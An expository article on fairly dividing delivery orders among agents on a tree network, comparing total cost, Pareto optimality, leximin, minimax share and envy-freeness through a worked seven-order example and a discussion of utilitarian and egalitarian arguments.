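# Total cost, Pareto efficiency and leximin fairness in dividing tasks over a shared network

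## The model: tasks on a tree and the ways to judge a division

Fair division is the study of how to split goods or burdens among several parties so that each has reason to accept the result. It belongs partly to economics and partly to computer science. Researchers call the burdens chores, such as shifts to cover, rooms to clean or parcels to deliver. Many chores are indivisible, meaning that one person has to do the whole chore, so an exactly equal split is often impossible. Much of the theory also assumes that the cost to a person of doing two chores is the sum of what each costs alone.

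A driver who takes a parcel to the far end of a road passes every other house on it, and can serve those houses with little or no extra travel. Splitting the houses between two drivers evens out the work, but it sends both of them down the same road. There are several reasonable ways to judge a division of the parcels. One is to minimize the total distance. Another is Pareto optimality, which requires that no other division would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. A third is leximin, which makes the heaviest workload as light as possible, then the second heaviest, and so on. These criteria can select different divisions on the same network.

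Hosseini, Narang and Wąs (2023) made all of this exact with a mathematical model in *Fair Distribution of Delivery Orders*. They presented the work at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2024 and published a further version under the same title in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Researchers had already studied vehicle routing extensively, looking for the shortest or fastest way to serve a set of addresses with a fleet. That research mostly optimises for the fleet as a whole and doesn't address whether individual drivers are treated fairly.

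### The delivery problem

A delivery instance consists of n agents and a tree with one marked vertex, the hub. A tree is a connected network of points (vertices) and links (edges) without loops, so exactly one path joins any two vertices. Every agent's trip starts and ends at the hub, and each other vertex holds one order, such as a parcel for the house there. The tree has m orders and m edges, because exactly one edge leads from each order's vertex toward the hub. An allocation A = (A₁, …, Aₙ) gives each order to exactly one agent. The set Aᵢ is agent i's bundle, and it may be empty.

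The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Every edge has length 1, and a given bundle costs every agent the same. Agents can carry any number of parcels, so one trip always suffices. Only travel counts, so dropping a parcel at a house the agent is already passing adds no cost. Hosseini and colleagues suggest capacity limits, agents with different costs and networks with several hubs as future work.

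Trees occur in practice. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a group delivering leaflets to every door in an American suburb with a cul-de-sac layout, where houses typically stand at even distances. Trees also make the model much easier to handle than networks with loops, because the shortest tour through a given set of houses is easy to find. If the network has loops and edges of different lengths, finding that tour includes the travelling salesperson problem, so even the cost of a single bundle is hard to compute. Unequal edge lengths on a tree cause less trouble, and *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders* (Hosseini and Schierreich, 2025) uses them in its version of the model.

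The model has no payments, so fairness depends on how the routes are divided. A firm that paid by the kilometre could give one driver nearly all the work and compensate that driver with higher pay. Hosseini and colleagues have in mind settings where this is impossible, such as volunteer deliveries for Meals on Wheels, and Hosseini and Schierreich add the example of postal workers on a fixed salary.

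### What a bundle costs

The cost of a bundle S, written c(S), is half the length of the shortest walk that starts at the hub, visits every order in S and returns to the hub. On a tree, an agent who goes out along an edge has to come back along it, so the shortest walk covers each of its edges exactly twice. Halving the length is a convenience that makes c(S) equal to the number of edges needed to connect the bundle to the hub.

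Hosseini and colleagues work with an example of two agents and seven orders, a to g. The hub is h:

```
a --- h --- b --- d --- e --- f --- g
            |
            c
```

The seven edges are h–a, h–b, b–c, b–d, d–e, e–f and f–g. An agent who serves only f travels along four edges and has cost 4. An agent who serves only g has cost 5. An agent who serves both has cost 5, rather than 4 + 5 = 9, because f is on the way to g.

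So the price of taking on g depends on what the agent already has. It is 5 for an agent with an empty bundle and 1 for an agent who already serves f. Mathematicians call a cost function with this pattern submodular: an extra order adds less, or at least no more, when the bundle is already larger. Formally, for any two bundles S ⊆ T and any order x outside T,

c(T ∪ {x}) − c(T) ≤ c(S ∪ {x}) − c(S).

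This holds on every tree because the extra cost of adding x to a bundle comes only from the edges on x's path to the hub that the bundle does not already use. The larger bundle T uses every edge that S uses, so adding x to T requires no more new edges than adding x to S.

Savings arise only where paths overlap. A branch is a neighbour of the hub together with everything that agents reach through it. The tree has two branches, one with only a and the other with the six orders from b to g. Since a and g are on different branches, an agent who serves both has a cost of 1 + 5 = 6, with no saving.

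The cost function belongs to a narrower class, the coverage functions. *Learning Coverage Functions and Private Release of Marginals* (2013) defines a coverage function by taking a universe of weighted elements and assigning each item a set of them. The value of a collection of items is the total weight of the union of their sets. In the delivery model, the elements are the edges, each with weight 1, and an order's set contains the edges on its path to the hub. The path from f has four edges, and the path from g has the same four plus f–g, so their union has five edges and the cost of {f, g} is 5.

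If edges may differ in length, the model also covers ordinary chores with identical, additive costs. Each chore sits at the end of its own edge from the hub, and the edge's length equals the chore's cost. Costs then add because no two paths overlap, whereas the paths to deliveries can share edges, which accounts for everything unusual about them.

### Two standards of efficiency

An allocation is socially optimal (SO) if the sum of all agents' costs is as low as possible. On a tree this minimum is easy to find. Every edge leads to at least one order, so at least one agent has to cross it, and the total can never fall below m. A single agent who serves everything crosses each edge once and reaches m exactly. An allocation is therefore SO if and only if

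c(A₁) + … + c(Aₙ) = m,

which happens when no two agents cross the same edge. In the example the minimum is 7. Hosseini and Schierreich use the name "utilitarian optimal" for the same condition, since it looks at the sum of everyone's costs and at nothing else.

Allocation A Pareto dominates allocation B if c(Aᵢ) ≤ c(Bᵢ) for every agent i and c(Aⱼ) < c(Bⱼ) for at least one agent j. An allocation is Pareto optimal (PO) if no allocation Pareto dominates it, which means no agent can get a shorter trip unless another agent gets a longer one.

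The allocation in which one agent serves {a, b, f} and the other serves {c, d, e, g} fails this test. Their costs are 5 and 6, and both travel far up the same road, one as far as f and the other all the way to g. If the first agent trades f for c, the bundles become {a, b, c} and {d, e, f, g}, and the costs fall to 3 and 5, so both agents are better off.

Pareto optimality does not prevent lopsided allocations, so fairness needs its own definitions. For example, giving all seven orders to one agent is Pareto optimal, because any change that shortens this agent's trip must send the idle agent out of the hub.

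### Four standards of fairness

Leximin came into economics and philosophy as a rule about welfare. *The Fairness of Leximin in Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Chen and Liu, 2020) traces it to Amartya Sen and John Rawls, and describes it as the rule that maximises the lowest utility (how well off a person is), then the second lowest, and so on. In the delivery problem the numbers are costs, so the worst-off agent is the one with the highest cost, and leximin makes that cost as low as possible. The "min" in the name still refers to the person with the least welfare.

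The cost profile of an allocation lists the agents' costs from highest to lowest, for instance (5, 3). One allocation leximin dominates another if its profile has the smaller number at the first place where the two profiles differ. An allocation is leximin optimal if no allocation leximin dominates it. The profile (5, 4) beats (6, 1) because 5 is less than 6, even though its total is higher, 9 against 7. The profile (5, 3) in turn beats (5, 4) because the highest costs tie and 3 is less than 4.

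The minimax share (MMS) keeps only the first step of this comparison. It is the lowest value that the highest cost can take:

MMS = min over all allocations A of max(c(A₁), …, c(Aₙ)).

An allocation is MMS if no agent's cost exceeds this number. The idea goes back to Budish (2008), who wanted a fair way to assign seats in university courses without using money. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* defines a person's maximin share as the best result he can guarantee himself when he divides the objects into bundles and expects the others to leave him the worst one. For costs, maximin becomes minimax, because the divider wants to make the largest burden as small as possible.

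In general each agent has their own share, but when agents have identical costs their shares are equal, so one threshold applies to the whole instance. In the example it is 5. Some agent has to serve g, which costs at least 5, and the bundles {d, e, f, g} and {a, b, c} show that no agent has to travel more than that. Every leximin optimal allocation is MMS, since leximin minimises the highest cost first. The converse is false, since (5, 4) satisfies MMS but is not leximin optimal. MMS only requires the second agent's cost to be at most 5 as well.

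Envy-freeness (EF) instead compares agents' bundles with one another. Chen and Liu credit it to Foley (1967). An allocation is envy-free if c(Aᵢ) ≤ c(Aⱼ) for every pair of agents i and j, so no agent would prefer another's bundle. When all agents have the same cost function, this is possible only if their bundles cost the same. With one order and two agents, no allocation is envy-free.

Where equality is possible, it can be wasteful. In the example, one agent can serve {b, d, f, g} and the other {a, c, e}. Both have cost 5, so neither envies the other. But the second agent goes out to e only to deliver a parcel that the first agent carries past the door anyway, and the total is 10 where 7 would do. (Hosseini and colleagues present the bundles {a, b, f} and {c, d, e, g} as a plausible fair solution that minimises the discrepancy in costs. Those bundles leave a gap of 1, and this allocation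 closes it.)

Equal costs can still be unfair by the MMS standard, as Hosseini and colleagues show with two agents and four orders. Suppose a tree has two branches, each a road with a near house at distance 1 from the root and a far house at distance 2. If each agent serves the far house on one road and the near house on the other, both travel 2 + 1 = 3 and neither envies the other. If each took one whole road instead, both would travel only 2, which is their minimax share.

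Because exact equality is so often impossible, researchers usually work with a weaker condition, envy-freeness up to one item (EF1). Budish proposed a version for goods under the name "envy bounded by a single good". His illustration has two people who share a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. If one gets the big diamond and the ugly rock, the other may be envious, but the envy disappears once the big diamond leaves the first person's bundle. With chores, taking something away from the envied person would only make their position more attractive. The definition therefore removes a chore from the envious agent's own bundle, as Mahara (2025), in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, also does. An allocation of orders is EF1 if, for every pair of agents i and j, either Aᵢ is empty or there is an order x in Aᵢ with

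c(Aᵢ \ {x}) ≤ c(Aⱼ).

An agent may have a longer trip than another agent, provided that dropping some single order would make the trip no longer than the other agent's.

Dropping an order on a tree saves only the cost of the edges that no other order in the bundle needs, whereas dropping a chore under additive costs saves its full cost. For example, the bundles {g} and {b, d, e, f, g} both cost 5. Dropping g reduces the cost of the first to 0, because the agent stays at the hub, but reduces the cost of the second only to 4, because the agent still has to go to f. Dropping b, d, e or f from the larger bundle instead saves nothing.

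EF1 therefore differs from the other criteria. SO, PO, leximin, MMS and envy-freeness depend only on the costs, so two allocations with the same cost profile either both satisfy a given criterion or both fail it. EF1 also depends on which orders produce those costs. Suppose one agent serves {a, c, g} and the other {b, d, e, f}, at costs of 7 and 4. Without g the first agent's cost would be only 3, so the allocation is EF1. If e moves to the first agent's bundle, the costs are still 7 and 4, since the first agent was already passing e and the second still has to reach f. But without g the first agent would still have to go as far as e, at a cost of 5, and dropping any other order would not lower the cost further. Since 5 is more than 4, the new allocation is not EF1.

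If two agents have the same additive costs, every MMS allocation is EF1, because otherwise moving one chore from the higher-cost bundle to the other would lower the highest cost. Shared travel breaks this implication in the delivery model, where EF1 does not imply MMS either. Hosseini and colleagues show both failures on the seven-order tree. The bundles {d, e, f, g} and {a, b, c} meet the minimax share of 5 but are not EF1, since the first agent's cost without g would still be 4 and the second agent's cost is only 3. The bundles {c, d, e, g} and {a, b, f} are EF1, but their costs are 6 and 5, and 6 exceeds the minimax share.

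### The seven-order tree under every criterion

Two agents can divide seven orders in 2⁷ = 128 ways. The Pareto optimal ones are easier to find by starting with g. The agent that serves g crosses h–b, b–d, d–e, e–f and f–g, passing b, d, e and f on the way. Giving those four orders to the same agent keeps its cost at 5 plus whatever a and c add, and can only lower the other agent's cost. So any allocation can be changed to have one agent serve b, d, e, f and g without making either agent worse off. That leaves four ways to assign a and c.

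If the other agent takes both a and c, that agent crosses h–a, h–b and b–c, and the costs are (5, 3). If the other agent takes only a, the agent who serves g detours one edge to c, and the costs are (6, 1). If the other agent takes only c, the costs are (6, 2), since both agents cross h–b. If one agent takes everything, the costs are (7, 0).

The profile (6, 2) is dominated, because (6, 1) is better for one agent and equal for the other. None of the remaining three dominates another, because the higher cost rises and the lower cost falls at each step from (5, 3) to (6, 1) to (7, 0). The Pareto frontier, the set of cost profiles that Pareto optimal allocations can produce, is therefore (5, 3), (6, 1) and (7, 0). Hosseini and colleagues obtain the same three with a recursive algorithm that works on any tree.

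The totals are 8, 7 and 7. Leximin selects (5, 3), which has the lowest highest cost. The other two profiles are socially optimal, including the one in which a single agent does all the work. So no allocation on this tree is both leximin optimal and socially optimal. The two criteria differ here only because of the edge h–b, which both agents have to cross if the second is to serve c. Having both cross it adds 1 to the total and shortens the longest trip by 1.

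Hosseini and colleagues prove that no allocation of this tree is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. Suppose, for example, that one agent serves {e, f, g} and the other {a, b, c, d}. The costs are (5, 4), with a total of 9. This allocation is EF1 because removing g would reduce the first agent's cost to 4, the same as the second's. It is not Pareto optimal because the first agent passes d anyway, so if the second agent hands d over, the costs become (5, 3). The new allocation is no longer EF1. For additive costs, Mahara has proved that an allocation with both properties always exists, even when the same chore has different costs for different agents.

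The table lists the frontier allocations first and then three of the allocations that they dominate.

| One agent serves | The other serves | Costs | Total | SO | PO | Leximin | MMS | EF | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, d, e, f, g | a, c | (5, 3) | 8 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| b, c, d, e, f, g | a | (6, 1) | 7 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| all seven | nothing | (7, 0) | 7 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
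| e, f, g | a, b, c, d | (5, 4) | 9 | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| b, d, f, g | a, c, e | (5, 5) | 10 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| c, d, e, g | a, b, f | (6, 5) | 11 | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

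## Lowest total cost: what it requires and who bears it

Both socially optimal divisions of the seven-order tree give one agent all or nearly all of the work. The same happens on many trees, because social optimality restricts how agents may divide a branch.

### Whole branches

Hosseini and colleagues prove that an allocation is SO if and only if each branch goes entirely to one agent. Suppose each branch does. No other agent has an order in that branch, so only one agent crosses its edges, and each edge counts once. The total is therefore m, the minimum.

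Suppose two agents each serve an order in the same branch. Both have to cross the edge from the hub to the branch's first vertex, which is the only way in. That edge counts twice and every other edge counts at least once, so the total is at least m + 1 and the allocation is not SO.

Giving everything to one agent always minimizes total cost, because it splits no branch. A hub with k branches has nᵏ socially optimal allocations, one for each way of assigning the k branches to n agents. The seven-order tree has two branches and two agents, so it has 2² = 4 such allocations. Two have the profile (6, 1) and two have (7, 0), since either agent can take the larger share.

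At most k agents can have any work. If the hub has only one neighbour, as when a depot stands at the end of a driveway, only one agent can work, however many roads branch off beyond the driveway.

### Combining the lowest total with fairness

A bundle of whole branches costs the number of orders in it, because each order adds one edge. Whether an allocation is EF1 depends on how much each agent can save by dropping one order. Dropping an order at a dead end saves one edge, and dropping any other order saves nothing, since the agent still has to pass it. Every non-empty bundle of whole branches contains a dead end, so its owner can always save exactly 1. An SO allocation is therefore EF1 if and only if no two agents' costs differ by more than 1. Such an allocation exists exactly when the branches can be sorted into n groups whose numbers of orders differ by at most 1.

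MMS requires that no group contain more orders than the minimax share. The share is calculated over all allocations, including those that split branches, so it can be lower than any allocation of whole branches can achieve. On the seven-order tree, the share is 5, but one branch alone has six orders.

The EF1 condition is stricter than the MMS condition. If the group sizes differ by at most 1, the largest is m/n rounded up. The costs always sum to at least m, so no allocation can have a lower maximum cost. An allocation that is SO and EF1 is therefore also MMS.

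The converse fails on a tree with three roads from the hub, each with a near house and a far house. If two agents take whole roads, the best they can do is split the costs (4, 2). This split is MMS because one agent must serve at least two of the three far houses, which costs at least 4. It is not EF1 because dropping one order only reduces the first agent's cost to 3, which is still more than the second agent's cost of 2.

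Finding a suitable grouping is computationally hard in general. For EF1, however, a quick test rules out many trees.

### The centre test

The centre of a tree, which graph theorists often call the median, is the set of vertices with the smallest total distance to all vertices. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with two or more agents, an allocation can be both SO and EF1 only if the hub lies in the centre.

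To see why, take such an allocation and any branch B. One agent serves all of B, so every other agent's orders lie outside it, and each of those agents has at most m − |B| orders. Costs may differ by at most 1, so

|B| ≤ m − |B| + 1.

The tree has m + 1 vertices including the hub, so B contains at most half of them. Moving one edge farther from the hub into B changes the distance to every vertex by 1. The distance increases for all the vertices outside B, which are at least half of the total, so the sum of distances cannot fall. The same holds for every branch, so no vertex has a smaller sum than the hub.

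On the seven-order tree, the hub h is not in the centre. From h, the distances are 1 to a and b, 2 to c and d, 3 to e, 4 to f and 5 to g, which add up to 18. From b the sum is 14, because moving from h to b brings six vertices one step closer and puts h and a one step farther away. The sum from d is also 14, and every other vertex has a higher sum. The centre is therefore {b, d}, and no allocation of this tree is both SO and EF1.

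If the trips start at b, and the house at h receives a parcel instead, the lowest total cost of 7 becomes compatible with EF1. The roads are the same and there are still seven orders, but the branches are now {h, a}, {c} and {d, e, f, g}. One agent can take the last branch at a cost of 4, and the other can take the rest at a cost of 3.

The centre test is necessary but not sufficient. On the tree with three two-house roads, the sum of distances is 9 from the hub, 12 from a near house and 17 from a far house, so the centre contains only the hub. Two agents still cannot achieve SO and EF1 together, but three can by taking one road each. The result therefore depends on the number of agents, which is not part of the test.

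A tree's centre never has more than two vertices, so in a large tree few of the hub's possible positions pass this test. Hosseini and colleagues generated 1,000 random trees of each size and found that the share with an allocation that is both SO and EF1 fell sharply as the trees grew. They attribute the fall to the test.

### The utilitarian case

The classic argument for minimising a total comes from utilitarianism. For a fixed group of people, utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another if and only if the sum of everyone's well-being is greater. The argument needs three premises to apply to deliveries, where burden is measured in edges.

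The first requirement is that burdens can be compared between people. It must make sense to say that an extra edge for one driver matters more or less than an edge saved for another. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, point out that this is a modest requirement, because it involves comparing gains and losses without having to know who is better off overall.

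Minimising total cost also assumes that each unit of cost counts equally, whoever bears it. This rules out favouritism, but it is not enough to justify ranking divisions by their sum. Leximin is also impartial, since swapping the drivers' names in a cost profile does not change how leximin ranks it.

The two criteria differ because lowest total cost counts an additional unit the same whoever bears it, even when one person already bears far more than another. Blackorby and colleagues call this condition incremental equity, meaning that a given gain or loss to a single person has the same value whoever receives it. They prove that incremental equity and the weak Pareto principle, which states that a change is an improvement if it makes everyone better off, together produce exactly the utilitarian ranking.

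The profiles (7, 0) and (5, 3) illustrate the proof. From (4, 3), adding an edge to the first driver's trip gives (5, 3), and adding it to the second driver's gives (4, 4), so by incremental equity these are equally good. Shifting burden from one driver to the other step by step in the same way shows that (7, 0) and (3.5, 3.5) are also equally good. No allocation of the tree produces (3.5, 3.5), but the ranking covers every conceivable profile. Both drivers are better off at (3.5, 3.5) than at (4, 4), so (7, 0) is better than (5, 3).

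Someone who thinks that (5, 3) is better must reject one of the steps, and incremental equity is the obvious candidate. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, offered a way to derive a sum without assuming it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, reconstruct his main argument from two premises about risk. The first is that individual and moral evaluations both follow expected utility theory, so the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. The second, Ex-Ante Pareto, is that a gamble that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

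Consider two gambles about tomorrow's deliveries. In one, a coin toss decides whether both drivers travel 7 edges or both stay at home. In the other, the coin decides which driver travels 7 edges while the other stays at home. Each driver faces the same chances in both gambles, so by Ex-Ante Pareto they are equally good. Writing V for the moral value of an outcome, expected utility theory then gives

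V(7, 7) + V(0, 0) = V(7, 0) + V(0, 7).

If V(0, 0) is set to zero, the badness of two burdens together equals the sum of their badness separately. Extending this reasoning to all outcomes gives a weighted sum of individual utilities.

An egalitarian can object to treating the gambles as equal, because the first always leaves the drivers with equal amounts of work and the second never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* credits the philosopher John Broome with a puzzle of this kind.

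Another objection is that the theorem's utility numbers may not measure well-being, because they come from rankings of gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following Broome, call this the "standard objection". Amartya Sen saw Harsanyi's results as representation theorems with little ethical significance. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) answers him by starting from an independent utilitarian ranking of riskless options. It proves that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate outcomes by a weighted version of that utilitarian sum. This strengthens the link to utilitarianism, but equal weights still need a separate argument.

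The difference between utility and distance matters more for deliveries. A driver might prefer a guaranteed trip of 4 edges to a coin toss between 7 and 0, even though the toss averages only 3.5. For that driver, disutility grows faster than distance. Harsanyi's theorem would then support minimising the sum of the drivers' disutilities, which need not equal the total distance.

His other well-known argument has the same limitation. In it, an impartial observer chooses with an equal chance of being anyone in the group. If the observer cares only about average distance, they choose (7, 0), with an expected trip of 3.5, over (5, 3), with an expected trip of 4. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a very risk-averse observer comes close to looking only at the worst position, which here favours (5, 3).

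### The objection from distribution

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected that under utilitarianism even a tiny gain in the total outweighs the most blatant inequality. Delivery trees can produce extreme cases of this trade-off. Suppose a single edge leads from the hub to a junction, where it splits into two roads of 50 houses each. If two drivers take one road each, both travel 51 edges, for a total of 102. Because the hub has only one branch, social optimality requires one driver to make every delivery, at a cost of 101, while the other makes none. This lowers the total by 1 but nearly doubles the longest trip, from 51 edges to 101.

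A utilitarian can reply that we should add up the burdens of trips rather than their lengths. Suppose that, because drivers tire, the burden of a trip is the square of its length. The frontier profiles of the seven-order tree then have total burdens of 49 for (7, 0), 37 for (6, 1) and 34 for (5, 3), so minimising total burden selects the leximin allocation, (5, 3). Blackorby and colleagues make the general point that utilitarians do not care how a fixed total of well-being is distributed, but may still care about inequality in the things that produce it.

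Sen anticipated this reply. If everyone has the same utility function and each extra slice of a fixed cake is worth less than the last, maximising the sum produces equal shares. He called this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because the result depends on the shape of the utility function, and equality itself has no value in the calculation. The squares could also represent a moral judgement that heavy burdens deserve extra weight, even if drivers don't tire. Blackorby and colleagues call rules of this type generalised utilitarianism. Such a rule gives the same ranking here, but the reason is a concern with how burdens are distributed.

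In Sen's best-known example, one of two people is disabled and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. Maximising the sum of their utilities can then give the disabled person less income as well, because an extra unit of income gives the other person more utility. Shared travel leads to a similar result even though the drivers are identical. Suppose one driver serves b, d, e, f and g at a cost of 5, and the other serves a at a cost of 1. Adding order c would raise the first driver's cost by 1 or the second driver's by 2. The lowest total therefore requires giving c to the driver who already travels farther, because the orders that driver already has make c less costly to add.

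This is a strong objection to judging a single day's unpaid work by total cost alone. Defenders of that criterion can still argue that the division of trips is only part of the arrangement, and that the drivers can deal with the inequality through payments or by taking turns.

### Compensating the loaded driver

Moving from (5, 3) to (7, 0) adds 2 edges to the first driver's travel and removes 3 from the second's. If the second driver pays the first the equivalent of 2.5 edges, their net burdens are 4.5 and 2.5, so both are better off than before. If money can replace travel at a fixed rate, payments can make everyone better off in any move from an allocation that is not socially optimal to one that is, because the drivers who gain save more travel than the others take on.

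This resembles a test that the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939, under which a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard dilemma for it. If the gainers do pay, everyone gains, and the Pareto principle is enough to justify the change. If they don't, the losers are still worse off, and the possibility of compensation is little comfort to them. Such tests also tend to favour the rich, who can offer more for what they want. For example, a well-off driver could pay to avoid the long road every day.

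So the reply works only where payments actually happen. It does not cover unpaid volunteers or the fixed-salary workers whom Hosseini and Schierreich consider. An employer paying fixed salaries may keep the savings from a shorter total distance, on fuel for example, while the driver with the long route earns the same as before. The employer could share the savings, but minimizing the total does not ensure this.

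### Taking turns

Drivers can share the work without payments by taking turns. If two drivers alternate between (7, 0) and (0, 7), each travels 3.5 edges a day on average, compared with 4 if they alternate roles in the leximin allocation. Both drivers therefore travel less over two days by alternating the allocation that looks most unequal on any one day.

The advantage is general because when n agents rotate through the roles of an allocation with total cost T, each has an average cost of T/n. A socially optimal allocation has the lowest T, so rotating it gives everyone the same average and makes that average as small as possible. Rotation also gives a reason to prefer some socially optimal allocations to others, since alternating (6, 1) gives the same average as alternating (7, 0) with a shorter busy day. The table compares the three options for the seven-order tree and includes the illustration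 in which burden is the square of distance.

| Profile in alternation | Average distance each | Longest day | Gap after an odd number of days | Average squared burden each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| (6, 1) | 3.5 | 6 | 5 | 18.5 |
| (7, 0) | 3.5 | 7 | 7 | 24.5 |

The last column shows how much the argument depends on adding up distance. If long days are disproportionately tiring, both drivers are better off alternating the leximin roles, even though they travel farther.

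Minimising the total does not require the drivers to take turns. Over two days the sum is 14 whether they alternate or the same one does everything twice. The economist Peter Diamond raised a parallel problem about chance in 1967, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. If total utility is the same whichever of two people receives a benefit, a planner who maximises expected total utility must be indifferent between tossing a coin and picking one of them, although only the coin gives them equal prospects. The case for taking turns therefore depends on a concern for fairness that the drivers add to the goal of minimising the total.

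When tasks are divided repeatedly, fairness and efficiency can depend on the period over which they are judged. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023) distinguishes fairness overall, judged by everything each person receives across all rounds, from fairness in every round. It also proves that a sequence of allocations that is Pareto optimal overall is Pareto optimal in each round, but that the converse can fail. For example, if two delivery drivers alternate the leximin roles, the allocation is Pareto optimal every day, but after two days they have travelled (8, 8), whereas alternating (7, 0) would have given them (7, 7). Insisting on the minimax share every day therefore makes each driver travel one more edge over the two days.

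Whether that is worth accepting depends partly on how long the arrangement lasts. *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (2026) is about assigning each person one item per day so that the assignments remain fair after each day, without money or randomisation. Alternating (7, 0) does badly by such a standard, because the drivers' total distances differ by 7 edges after every odd number of days. But the gap never grows. After 101 days the totals are 357 and 350, which few people would call unfair, whereas a volunteer who drives 7 edges on the first day and then leaves has done all the driving up to that point.

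Taking turns also relies on the same job imposing the same burden each time. *Repeatedly Matching Items to Agents Fairly and Efficiently* (Caragiannis and Narang, 2022) studies settings where the value of an item to a person changes with how often that person has had it, such as laboratories that share research facilities. A solution that is fair once may then become unfair when repeated. A driver may learn the road to g and find it easier, or may come to dread it. The burden can also change with new addresses, since tomorrow's long route may be much longer than today's.

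Even with a rota, each day's allocation must fit within the drivers' shifts. If a shift allows at most 6 edges, the drivers can alternate (6, 1) and average 3.5 each. If it allows only 5, every feasible allocation of the seven-order tree is MMS and none is socially optimal. The total is then at least 8 a day, and the lowest equal average is 4, which the two drivers reach by alternating the leximin roles.

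## Pareto optimality and the rule against wasted trips

People who want the lowest total prefer (7, 0) to (5, 3), and people who want leximin prefer the reverse. Both groups would reject (5, 4), because (5, 3) shortens one driver's trip without lengthening the other's. Pareto optimality rules out exactly the allocations that can be improved in this way.

### What the two criteria share

Every SO allocation is PO. If allocation B Pareto dominates allocation A, B has a lower total, so A was not SO.

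Every leximin optimal allocation is also PO. Suppose again that B dominates A, and list the costs in each from highest to lowest. Let x be the k-th highest cost in A. At least n − k + 1 agents have a cost of x or less in A, and none of them has a higher cost in B, so the k-th highest cost in B is also x or less. The two lists can't be identical, because B has the lower total. B has the smaller number at the first place where they differ, so B leximin dominates A, and A is not leximin optimal.

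On the seven-order tree, only eight of the 128 allocations are Pareto optimal. Two have the profile (7, 0), two have (6, 1) and four have (5, 3), where both drivers pass b and either can serve it. Pareto optimality doesn't rank these three profiles, so ranking them requires weighing one driver's loss against the other's gain.

How many allocations PO rules out depends on the tree. If every house has its own edge from the hub, all allocations have the same total, so none can dominate another and all are PO. If all the houses stand along a single road, whoever goes to the last house passes all the others on the way, so the only PO profile is (m, 0, …, 0), which is also the SO and leximin profile.

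### Non-wastefulness

Hosseini and Schierreich propose a weaker standard of efficiency called non-wastefulness, based partly on similar conditions in research on stable matching and auctions. An allocation is non-wasteful if, for every order v, the agent who serves v also serves a dead end at or beyond v. A dead end is an order with no other order beyond it, so the condition holds automatically for dead ends themselves.

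Under this condition, no driver can shorten their trip by handing a single order to another driver without lengthening the other's trip. On the seven-order tree, the (5, 4) allocation, with bundles {e, f, g} and {a, b, c, d}, violates it. The only dead end at or beyond d is g, which is in the other bundle. Handing d to the driver who goes to g saves the other driver the edge b–d and gives (5, 3). Order b can stay where it is because the driver who serves it also serves the dead end c.

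The same kind of handover proves that every PO allocation is non-wasteful. Suppose that agent i serves v but no dead end at or beyond it. Among i's orders at or beyond v, choose an order u with none of i's other orders beyond it. Since u is not a dead end, some other agent j serves an order beyond u and passes u on the way. If i hands u to j, j's trip stays the same and i saves at least the edge leading to u, so the original allocation was not PO.

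The converse fails, because a swap can sometimes improve a non-wasteful allocation. Hosseini and Schierreich give an example with three agents, where the original allocation is non-wasteful and meets the minimax share. Agent 3 then gives order u to agent 1 and takes two orders in return, v and the order just before it on the road. This lowers agent 1's cost and leaves agent 3's unchanged.

The seven-order tree gives a simpler example. Suppose one driver serves {a, b, d, e, f, g} and the other serves only c, at costs of 6 and 2. This allocation is non-wasteful. Moving a to the second bundle would give (5, 3), which lengthens the shorter trip, and moving c to the first would give (7, 0), which lengthens the longer one. But if the drivers swap a for c, the costs are (6, 1). One driver's cost falls and the other's stays the same, so the original allocation is not PO. This tree has 12 non-wasteful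 allocations: the eight that are PO and four with the profile (6, 2).

### Repairing an allocation

Hosseini and Schierreich also give a procedure that makes any allocation non-wasteful without raising anyone's cost. It leaves every dead end with its current agent and hands out all the other orders afresh:

1. Take the dead ends one at a time, first all of agent 1's, then all of agent 2's, and so on.
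2. From each dead end, follow the path toward the hub and give every order on it to the agent who serves that dead end.
3. Stop at the hub, or at the first order that already has a new owner, and go on to the next dead end.

The procedure can stop early in step 3 without missing any orders, because once an order has a new owner, so does every order between it and the hub. Every order lies on the path from some dead end to the hub, so each one gets an owner, and that owner serves a dead end at or beyond it. No agent's cost rises, because agents receive only orders they have to pass on the way to their own dead ends. The procedure handles each vertex once, so its running time is linear in the size of the tree.

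Suppose one driver serves {c, d, e, g} at a cost of 6 and a second serves {a, b, f} at a cost of 5. Starting from c, the procedure gives c and b to the first driver. Starting from g, it gives that driver g, f, e and d, and stops at b. The second driver keeps only a, so the costs are now 6 and 1, and the total has fallen from 11 to 7. All of the saving goes to the second driver, who already had the shorter trip. The original allocation was EF1, but the new one is not. Hosseini and Schierreich show that on some trees every EF1 allocation is wasteful.

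The procedure does not always reach a PO allocation, because it never moves a dead end. If one driver starts with {a, g} and the other with {b, c, d, e, f}, the costs are again 6 and 5. The first driver keeps the dead ends a and g, and the second keeps c, so the repair leads to (6, 2). Reaching (6, 1) would require swapping a for c.

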